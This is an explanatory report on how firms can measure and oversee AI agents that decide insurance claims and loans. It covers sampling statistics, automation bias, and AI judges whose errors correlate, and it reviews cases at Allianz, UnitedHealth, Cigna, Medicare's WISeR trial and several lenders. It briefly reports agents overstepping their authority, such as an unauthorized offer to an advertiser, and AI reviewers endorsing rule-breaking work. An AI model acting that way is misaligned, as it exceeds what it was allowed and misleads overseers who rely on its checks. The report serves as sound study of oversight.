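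Newer models are more accurate, but their reliability has improved more slowly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It scored an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency stayed low across the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models still failed when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

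Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks. In one, other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the answer key, so the study used the remaining 26. A firm that writes its own test from old claims could easily make similar mistakes, since it would treat its adjusters' past decisions as the right answers.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. In *CoworkerBench*, agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work but only 61.3% of those on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. If the researchers had graded only the finished TV schedule, they would have missed the unauthorized offer to the advertiser. Giving the models more time to reason led to 30% fewer failures to take a required action, but only 10% fewer failures to hold back. The professionals who did the same workdays were no better at discretion than the average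 agent, though they worked at an unfamiliar company against a clock running at eight times normal speed.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that firms run tests repeatedly and set a minimum score for each kind of result before testing starts. Separate minimums would stop a good average from hiding a bad score on, say, compliance with rules. The tests would still cover only the situations their designers thought of, which may be why so many of VentureBeat's respondents had seen agents pass internal tests and then fail with customers.

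### Samples of finished work

A sample comes from the firm's real cases, missing pages included. Suppose an insurer picks 300 finished claims at random, has an adjuster examine them again, and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is p, each claim is correct with probability 1 − p, and all n claims in the sample are correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set that probability to 5%:

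(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an insurer checks a random sample of 300 claims decided by an AI agent and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below about 1%. At any higher rate, a sample of that size would be error-free less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked. In 100,000 claims, that limit still allows for as many as 1,000 wrong decisions.

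Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% requires reviewing about 3,000 cases and finding no errors, which takes 500 hours at ten minutes each. In the invented claims department, where each review costs $15, that comes to $45,000, compared with $1.5 million to review all 100,000 claims. Sampling is therefore a cheap way to learn the error rate, but reviewers can correct only the errors in the sample.

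The bound is weaker if the reviewer misses errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of them finds errors at a rate of 0.6p, so 0.6p ≈ 3/n and the bound becomes p ≈ 5/n. If the reviewer finds no errors in 300 cases, the insurer can conclude only that the error rate is below about 1.7%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 5,000 cases with no errors found, or more than 800 hours of review. Even with a perfect reviewer, a single error in the 300 cases raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

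When the model changes, the firm has to review a new sample, because the old one came from an agent it no longer uses. New instructions or a fix for an error found in the sample can also make a new sample necessary. An insurer whose supplier updates the model every three months would need about 2,000 hours of review a year, roughly one full-time job, to keep showing an error rate below 0.1%. It could save time by running the old and new versions on the same claims and examining only those where they disagree, but it would then miss any errors that both versions make.

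Random sampling is also a poor way to find rare errors that repeat. Suppose one claim in 200 involves the slow-leak exclusion and the agent always misreads it. A random sample of 300 claims has a 22% chance of including none of these (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22), even though the agent decides 500 of every 100,000 claims wrongly. The insurer is more likely to find such errors if it samples more heavily from refusals, large payments and claims that involve unusual clauses. It then needs to weight the results when it estimates the overall error rate.

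### Human review

The 60% catch rate may be optimistic. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an experiment in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some wrong ratings that the researchers had planted. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off. Catching an error often made no difference to what they did next. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI system was wrong and 17% of cases where it was right.

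In the invented claims department, the agent gets 30 of every 1,000 claims wrong. Reviewers with these catch rates would find 13 of the 30 and also object to 97 correct decisions, so only about one objection in eight would be justified. Review would prevent about $14 of losses per claim (44% of $31.50), less than the $15 it costs, even counting claimants' losses. Claims adjusters may well be better at checking claims than these experts were at checking video ratings. But an insurer cannot know whether review is worth the money until it measures its own reviewers, which it could do by copying the experiment and slipping known errors into the queue.

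Wrong advice from a machine can also make people less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions to imitate a predictive model. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

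*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that had a similar result. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, from 2025, describes a test in which physicians were given lists of possible diagnoses from language models. The lists improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and biased lists removed much of the improvement.

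*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine relied on people recruited online, who had no stake in the task and earned more by working fast. The effect was much weaker, or absent, when experts did the kind of work they normally do. This is encouraging for claims departments, whose reviewers are also experts, but an adjuster with a long queue of files to approve has a reason to hurry, as the online participants did.

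People also miss errors when no machine is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes two trials in which researchers inserted errors into scientific manuscripts and sent them to peer reviewers. In one, 221 reviewers found an average of two of the eight errors. In the other, 203 reviewers caught roughly a third of the ten major errors, and 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the manuscript's conclusions did not follow from its results. A firm should therefore not expect near-perfect review just because its reviewers are well qualified.

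According to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people rely less on a machine's wrong answers when they have to decide on their own answer first. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make checking the answer easier than doing the whole task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether the person is accountable for the result.

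An insurer could show the reviewer the policy clause and the photograph next to the agent's decision instead of a page of reasoning. It could also hide the agent's decision until the reviewer has recorded their own. But deciding a claim from scratch costs nearly as much as not using the agent at all ($40 in the invented department), so the insurer can probably afford independent decisions only for a sample or for the riskiest claims.

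### AI systems that check other AI systems

A second AI system can review every case at low cost, but its accuracy depends heavily on the information it is given. In *CoworkerBench*, an AI judge with a written list of requirements agreed with a human reviewer on 93.1% of its rulings, while two human reviewers agreed with each other on 90.4%. Barres and colleagues also asked five leading models to read 446 workdays without the list and judge whether the agent had handled each one well. Four of the five objected to only 22% to 38% of the workdays that had failed. When a model approved a failed workday, its reasons did not mention the failure in 47% of cases. In another 39%, it described the act that broke the requirement and called it right.

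The judge performed well because people had already worked out what each task required. The researchers selected 100 tasks from more than 3,000 candidates, and outside reviewers checked whether the requirements were fair. A claims department can fairly easily write similar requirements for policy dates and payment limits, but with a requirement such as "the agent correctly decided whether the leak was sudden", the judge still has to work out whether the leak was sudden.

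An AI reviewer also needs access to the evidence. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer could look up a limited number of lines in a draft with a planted defect. It caught none of the defects with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine, enough to check every line. The experiment used one model and a task in which every line had a definite answer. Even so, a reviewer that reads only the agent's summary of a claim could hardly notice that the plumber's note also mentioned corrosion.

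AI judges also agree with experts most when they have something definite to check against. Dsouza and colleagues developed an AI judge that agreed with an expert more than 95% of the time on whether an underwriting answer matched a reference answer. When they used AI judges for the broader task of spotting invented facts, most flagged too much, including statements with some other fault. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), an AI reviewer looking for major errors in statistical analyses agreed with the majority of three human experts on 28 of 40 analyses. The experts agreed only weakly with one another, so it is unclear whether the AI reviewer or the majority was wrong on the other 12.

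A firm might save the 500 hours by having an AI judge check a sample of 3,000 claims. But *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding more test items does not remove the judge's own error. If the judge misreads the slow-leak exclusion in the same way as the agent, finding no errors in 3,000 claims is no better evidence that the agent applies the exclusion correctly than finding none in 300.

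Such shared mistakes are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and related questions. The effective number of independent judges is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The models are now old, and the sentences included many on which people disagree, so the exact figures would differ for claims.

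Suppose an agent and an AI checker each get 5% of an insurer's pay-or-refuse decisions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 25 claims in 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.391, both are wrong on about 211. The two systems agree on all of these claims, so an insurer that investigates only disagreements will miss them.

Asking several models and taking the majority answer does not reliably catch errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote did not always select it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Using a more accurate model as the checker is not enough either, because *Correlated Errors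 in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

Agents working as a team may also check less than one agent working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Either one agent did the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents, all running on the same model.

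With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and Mythos Preview had the smallest. Programs that missed more patients also cost less, so the teams were partly making a different trade-off between cases caught and cost. But the teams also tested the assembled program less often than a single agent did, and were less likely to fix a harm when they found one. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, finding harms and fixing them statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

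Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, because each agent kept to its own part. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most effective remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. The study covered only Claude models and a few tasks. But an insurer that has one agent read a claim, another value it and a third pay it divides the work in a similar way, and could also make one agent responsible for the whole claim.

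### Proof

Formal verification can make a property of a program certain. Someone writes an exact statement of what the program must do, called a specification, and then a mathematical proof that the program meets it for every input the specification covers. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing such proofs. The checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again, so no person has to review the proof.

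Formally verifying software without AI takes a great deal of expert labor. The best-known project, which verified the core of the seL4 operating system, took 20 person-years. Kleppmann predicts that AI will make formal verification much cheaper, so developers can afford to verify far more software. In Catalini and colleagues' model, more computing power makes doing the work cheaper but doesn't change the cost of checking it. AI could lower both costs for software with an exact specification.

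A proof covers only what the specification states. A proof that a program can never crash with a memory error, for example, does not show that the program does what its users want.

Nobody has an exact specification for a claim decision. To prove that an agent was right to refuse the water-damage claim, someone would have to define "sudden" precisely enough for a computer, and insurers, customers and courts do not all read the word the same way. They would also have to turn the condition of the pipe into data. Even a proof that the decision follows from the file would not show that the refusal was right if the plumber's note was wrong.

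Loan decisions have the same difficulty. Toles and colleagues give the example of an applicant who sends a roommate money every month through the payment app Venmo, which may or may not count as rent. They gave the models the lender guide from Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages and sets standards for them. The models' accuracy stayed the same or got worse, probably because the guide mostly covers procedure, not such borderline cases. Even if lenders agreed on an exact definition of rent, they would still have to forecast whether the borrower will repay, and no proof can settle that in advance.

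Proof is more useful for the ordinary software around an agent. An insurer could prove that its payment system never pays more than the policy limit, or never sends a refusal without an adjuster's approval. Those guarantees would hold however badly the agent behaved, though the adjuster could still approve a wrong refusal.

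## What has happened where AI handles insurance claims?

Insurers have mostly given AI agents the routine steps of a claim and kept a person for the final decision. To handle a claim, an insurer takes the report of the loss (intake), checks that the policy covers it, estimates the damage, looks for signs of fraud, and then pays or refuses. Blosfield (2026) reports in *Insurance AI's Next Test* that in November 2026 the head of ACORD Solutions Group, part of an organization that sets insurance data standards, described insurers as only beginning to look toward agents.

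### What insurers have handed over

The German insurer Allianz has given one of the fullest public accounts of a working claims agent. In July 2025 it launched Project Nemo in Australia, where seven AI agents handle claims of up to AUD 500 for food spoiled in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows a customer in Adelaide who loses AUD 250 of food in a 20-hour outage after a storm.

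A planner agent starts the work, and a cyber agent monitors data security. A coverage agent checks the policy, a weather agent confirms that a storm matches the claim, and a fraud agent looks for signs of fraud. A payout agent then calculates the payment. An audit agent reviews the process and writes a summary for a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. The claim reaches that person less than five minutes after the customer submits it.

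Food spoilage claims suit agents because weather records are easy to obtain and give independent evidence that the loss could have happened. The records can't show what was in the fridge, and the person who approves the payment starts from an agent's summary, which may omit something. Allianz may reasonably accept that risk for claims worth AUD 500 at most.

It would be harder to accept for larger claims. Allianz is considering agents for travel delays, simple motor claims and property damage, according to *AI trial provides blueprint for future, Allianz says*. A property claim like the one for the water-damaged kitchen depends on how long a pipe leaked, which no public record can show.

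Other insurers have concentrated on the intake of claims. Hippo uses a voice agent to take first reports of claims, and the Australian insurer Suncorp plans to use a team of agents as it overhauls customer service and how customers lodge claims, according to iTnews' *Suncorp turns to multi-agent AI for business transformation*. The US insurer Lemonade said that its chatbot, Jim, took 96% of first reports by the end of 2025 and that automation handled about 55% of all claims, as reported in TechSpot's *Claims adjusters say AI is making the insurance process harder, not easier* (2026). The 55% may include older rule-based automation, and it doesn't separate paid claims from refused ones.

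### Paying and refusing

That split is important because the insurer bears the loss from a wrong payment, while the claimant bears the loss from a wrong refusal. In the invented claims department, a person handles a claim for $40 and an agent for $1. Suppose the agent pays small claims without human review and sends an adjuster every claim it would refuse. If it wrongly pays 4% of these small claims, at an average of $250, the errors cost the insurer an average of $10 a claim. The agent is still $29 a claim cheaper than a person, and the insurer has good reason to look for the errors because it pays for them.

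If the agent also refuses claims by itself, each wrong refusal saves the insurer $250 unless the customer objects, so the insurer has less reason to look for these errors. An insurer can avoid this by automating only payments, although an automatic payment that is too small is partly a refusal. Automatic payment also attracts fraud, since anyone who discovers which false claims the agent will accept can submit more like them.

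Insurers argue that agents are faster and more consistent than people. Allianz reports that Nemo cut processing and settlement times by 80%, from several days to one day or a few hours. Allianz Australia still gave a figure of about 80% when it won an industry award in 2026, according to *Canstar salutes Allianz's 'smart tech' for food spoilage claims*. Small claims used to wait after a storm because adjusters were busy with the serious ones, so customers gain even if the agents are no more accurate than people. Some of the speedup may come simply from taking small claims out of the common queue.

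Allianz's account doesn't include an error rate, so it's unclear whether the faster decisions are as accurate as the old ones. It also doesn't include a measure of consistency, which matters because the agents in *CoworkerBench* often handled the same task differently from one run to the next.

### What adjusters report

The job-review site Glassdoor found that 98% of claims adjusters' reviews that mentioned AI were negative, the highest share of any occupation it examined. Many of the adjusters complained that managers were imposing tools that worked badly and made it harder to serve policyholders.

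Ahmad Jackson was an adjuster at a large insurer that began using AI for first reports. The system was meant to speed up routine cases and send difficult ones to people. Jackson said it often put claims in the wrong category and wrote faulty summaries, so adjusters had to move and correct the files. Sandy Avina, a former adjuster, said a smudge on an attorney's letter can lead an AI system to invent content, and a missing detail in a medical summary can lead to the wrong payment. Customers often don't know that AI was involved and may blame the adjuster.

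The 98% figure is weak evidence of how often the tools fail. If 1,000 adjusters wrote reviews and 50 mentioned AI, 49 complaints would produce that figure, and the other 950 adjusters might have found the tools useful or never used them. Adjusters also have other reasons to resent AI. Employment in the sector fell 21% between May 2025 and May 2026, and Glassdoor found that entry-level job postings had halved since 2025. Glassdoor's senior economist, Chris Martin, said that criticism of AI often rises when workers fear for their jobs or think their company is forcing unreliable technology on them.

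The specific accounts are better evidence than the percentage because they describe errors that an insurer could look for. They also show extra work that a figure for processing time can leave out. If an agent finishes intake in two minutes and an adjuster then spends 20 minutes moving the file and rewriting the summary, the insurer's records may show faster intake and attribute the extra time to the adjuster.

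Jackson still sees a use for AI in simple administration, such as extending a claimant's car rental, but wouldn't trust it with anything that takes judgment. Some managers seem to agree. In *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*, Davis (2026) interviews Clayton Matthews about catastrophe claims, adjuster training and the fraud that AI can't yet stop. The fall in entry-level jobs could make it hard to keep leaving decisions to people, because they learn to make them by handling routine claims.

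### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The longest record of disputed refusals comes from health insurance, and it mostly concerns systems older than AI agents. nH Predict is a model built by naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), the model compares a patient with a database of about six million others to forecast how many days of care the patient will need. It can't refuse anything by itself, so the dispute is about how closely UnitedHealth's staff followed its forecasts.

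The suit, filed in November 2023, accuses UnitedHealth of using nH Predict to refuse care to patients with Medicare Advantage plans, in breach of its insurance agreements. Private insurers offer these plans as an alternative to traditional Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

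The health news site STAT had earlier reported that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a forecast of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Staff had almost no room to depart from the projection if the goal applied to each patient, but they could have given one person more time and another less if it applied to an average over many patients.

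UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services division, said that staff use the tool as a guide when they tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

The court has not yet decided the case. Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law overrides several of the plaintiffs' claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the outcome depends on who made those decisions rather than on whether nH Predict's forecasts were accurate.

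In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance even if UnitedHealth never refused them anything, because the price included a human review that the company did not provide.

A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the nH Predict model in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time, so the model may not have caused the rise. The refusal rate also doesn't show how many of the refusals were wrong.

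The same order may produce better evidence, because it requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth must also disclose how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. It does not have to disclose the model's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs may learn how staff used the forecasts without being able to test their accuracy.

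UnitedHealth filed a *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) in September. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027, more than five years after Lokken's injury. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

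### Cigna and PxDx

The suit against the insurer Cigna concerns a simpler system called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"). It appears to be rule-based automation that compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna used it to reject hundreds of thousands of claims without the individual review that California law requires. Doctors signed the refusals, but according to the complaint they did so in batches, at about one claim per second.

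If the allegation is true, Cigna's doctors did not actually review the claims, because no doctor can read a medical file in a second. The problem would then go beyond automation bias, since the doctors would have had no time to form an opinion that could be biased. Cigna calls the suit baseless and says that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx (Hilton, *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*).

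A batch of refusals may contain few errors. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a written rule can apply that term correctly thousands of times. But a rule that uses only codes will miss cases where the patient's notes explain why the test was needed, and so will a doctor who doesn't open the file.

The plaintiffs have had trouble showing that the software affected them. Judge Dale Drozd found that three of them lacked standing to sue over PxDx after Cigna submitted a sworn statement from one of its doctors, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. A patient whose claim is refused sees only a letter and can't easily tell whether the decision came from a rule, a model or a person.

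Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported that in March 2025 Drozd let part of the suit proceed. Drozd dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits to six named plaintiffs, but allowed them to try again. Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs and a possible class of other patients, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, the two sides asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court has not ruled on whether Cigna's use of PxDx was lawful.

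### Why appeals don't give an error rate

News reports and social media posts often cite a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. The figure comes from the complaint against UnitedHealth, which alleges that about 90% of the refusals patients appealed were overturned. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so the 90% is based on roughly two refusals in every 1,000.

People who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Someone with a strong case, a large bill or a determined doctor has more reason to appeal than someone who knows that the plan excludes the treatment. Two invented insurers show how much this can distort the result, assuming that every appeal ends in the right decision:

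| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 500 (5%) | 6,000 (60%) |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 18 | 18 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 2 | 2 |
| Share of refusals appealed | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 90% | 90% |

The two insurers have identical appeal records, but B makes twelve times as many errors. The general relationship is

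r / (1 − r) = e / (1 − e) × a_w / a_c

where r is the reversal rate, e is the share of refusals that are wrong, a_w is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and a_c is the share of correctly refused people who appeal. A reversal rate of 90% makes the left side 9. For insurer B, that is odds of error of 1.5 (6,000 to 4,000) multiplied by 6, because wrongly refused customers were six times as likely to appeal. For insurer A, they were 171 times as likely. Without knowing the ratio of the appeal rates, nobody can calculate e from r.

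The complaint's appeal figures are compatible with almost any error rate. If patients appealed 0.2% of refusals and won 90% of those appeals, at least 0.18% of all refusals were wrong. If every refusal that wasn't appealed was also wrong, the share would be 99.98%.

For Medicare Advantage as a whole, the range is only a little narrower. According to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, private plans refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorization (approval before treatment) in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those refusals, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. At an 80% success rate, between 9.6% (about 307,000) and 97.6% of all the refusals were wrong.

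Even the lower limit counts every refusal reversed on appeal as an error. An insurer may refuse a request because a medical record is missing and approve it once the doctor sends the record. The refusal was correct on the evidence available, although the patient still had to wait. Reversal rates are also hard to compare between insurers. They differ by a factor of nearly two in some cases, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims*, but an insurer could have a high rate because it refuses carelessly or because only the strongest cases reach appeal.

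A high reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate. An insurer that loses nine appeals in ten could review a random sample of 300 refused claims, including ones nobody appealed. Insurer A would find about 15 errors and insurer B about 180.

### Medicare's WISeR trial

Medicare has been testing AI in prior authorization since January 2026. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, requires doctors in six states to get approval for 41 types of service that the government considers vulnerable to waste or fraud. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, hired six technology companies to review the requests and encouraged them to use AI. A human clinician must review every refusal.

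It is unclear what kind of AI the companies use or how much it decides. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS and obtained about 1,000 pages of records. It wrote in September 2026 that little was known about the systems. The trial is therefore evidence about AI-assisted refusals in general, but it can't show how well agents would do the work.

The companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but appeals are so rare that this may be a weak deterrent. CMS also scores the companies on the speed and accuracy of their decisions, although EFF found that a low score cuts their payments by only 5% to 10%. The regional contractors that normally process Medicare claims have no such stake in refusals, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews.

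Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared health records from the six WISeR states with trends elsewhere in the country. Over the first six months, patients in those states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services, according to *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026). Use of services outside the program did not change significantly, according to *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). This makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

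Levin-Scherz describes the missing treatments as low-value care, which is true of the services as a group, but some patients benefit from them. Neprash said the study can't yet show whether the care was wasteful or necessary. The study also doesn't separate refusals from delays, or from cases in which doctors stopped asking. The fall was largest in the first three months and smaller in the next three, which could reflect early delays that later eased.

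The WISeR contractor in Texas approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician had reviewed the rest, according to the Georgetown Center on Health Insurance Reforms' *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that were not approved at first (22 of every 38).

Since a clinician has to review every refusal, this figure doesn't depend on which patients choose to appeal. It isn't an error rate, because the first stage may be designed to pass doubtful requests to a physician. But it suggests that without the physicians, Texas patients would have had 38 of every 100 requests refused instead of 16. Private Medicare Advantage plans often approve more than 90% of requests, though for a different mix of services.

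EFF reported that two of the six companies together denied over 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, denied more than it approved. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS warned Virtix in March about blank or incomplete decision letters and patterns of denials that raised questions. Virtix acknowledged procedural problems and called them a natural part of a pilot program, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026).

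Many of the documented failures were administrative. CMS expected answers within three days, but one request waited 83 days. The New Jersey contractor, Genzeon, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter in early February, and the Arizona contractor, Zyter, had sent no letters by late February. Both largely blamed a rushed start. Hospitals in Washington state reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures they had once completed in about two weeks.

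Doctors told CMS that patients were crying in pain while they waited. Hanson points out that the agency's warning letters don't establish whether anyone lost necessary care. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that federal officials say prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs. Attempts in Congress to stop the trial have so far failed, and it is due to run until the end of 2031.

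About a month before the launch, the Ohio contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS its software was unfinished and not fully tested. CMS would not postpone the launch, so Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Patients in Ohio still faced delays. In feedback from March that EFF published, one provider described cases that had waited more than a month and a half and said patients were missing surgeries they needed.

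## What has happened where AI helps decide loans?

By late 2026, lenders mostly used AI agents for the paperwork that comes before a loan decision. Lenders say publicly that an agent typically collects documents and drafts a summary, and that a person then approves or refuses the loan. Predictive models often decide more than agents do. A set of these models at the student lender Earnest led to a $2.5 million settlement in 2025.

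### Scores, memos and decisions

Credit models predict whether an applicant will repay, and banks have checked such predictions for decades. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default, about 40 should default, and the bank can count how many do. Some lenders let these models make the decision. TD's *Our Strategy* describes an automated platform that uses machine learning to make credit decisions in the Canadian bank's car-loan business.

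TD's first AI agent, which works on mortgages and home equity loans, has a more limited job. TD (2026) said in May that the agent sorts the client's documents, calculates income, checks the figures against some of the bank's policies, looks for discrepancies and writes a memo for a human underwriter. It also gathers missing documents, according to Crosman's *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (2026). This work used to take 15 hours on average and now takes less than three minutes. TD says the results are more accurate, but it gave no error rate for the agent or the bank's staff. It plans to put agents into every step from application to the release of funds.

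Some US banks use agents in similar ways. First Internet Bank's compliance review of applicants for government-backed small business loans used to take eight to ten hours and now takes less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). Customers Bank is working with OpenAI on tools that collect documents and prepare credit memos and legal papers, while its bankers structure the deals. PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026) describes a pilot that aims to shorten the 30 to 60 days the bank's commercial loans usually take to close.

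Even when a person makes the decision, a mistake in the memo can determine the result. Suppose an applicant has $6,000 a month coming in, but $1,000 of it is a roommate's share of the rent. If the agent counts all of it as income, debt payments of $2,150 a month come to 36% of income, when the correct figure is 43%. A bank with a 40% limit would then approve a loan that exceeds its limit, and an underwriter who reads only the memo would not notice. But someone can catch this kind of error the same day by comparing the memo with the bank statements.

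The mortgage company Better has gone further than these banks. Its chief executive, Vishal Garg, said in Inman's *Better Claims Its New AI App Can Underwrite Loans In Seconds* (2026) that its Tinman Credit Decision Engine works inside ChatGPT and underwrites loans in a median time of 2 minutes 24 seconds. Garg said that licensed staff review any discrepancies, as well as files that require a licensed underwriter before funding, which leaves open whether anyone reviews the rest. If nobody does, those loans go through straight-through processing, meaning they are decided from start to finish with no person involved.

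It is also unclear how much of Better's decision comes from the language model. HousingWire describes the product as a conversational interface with investors' guidelines and pricing logic built in, so most of the decision may come from written rules. That would be a sensible design. Language models usually do worse than established predictive models at judging credit risk from tables of numbers, according to Tripathy and Buckmann's *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), but they can extract information from text that the older models cannot use.

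AI may also go from preparing loan decisions to making them without anyone formally deciding on the change. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks have often left their internal policies unchanged while using AI to score borrowers and write loan memos.

### Refused applicants leave no repayment record

Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and refuses 400. Two years later, 30 of the 600 have defaulted, so the lender knows that 95% of its approvals turned out well. Suppose also that 80 of the 400 refused applicants would have repaid. The lender has no record of these 80 mistakes because it never lent to those people. Statisticians call this problem selective labels, because the lender's decision determines which cases get a known outcome, or label.

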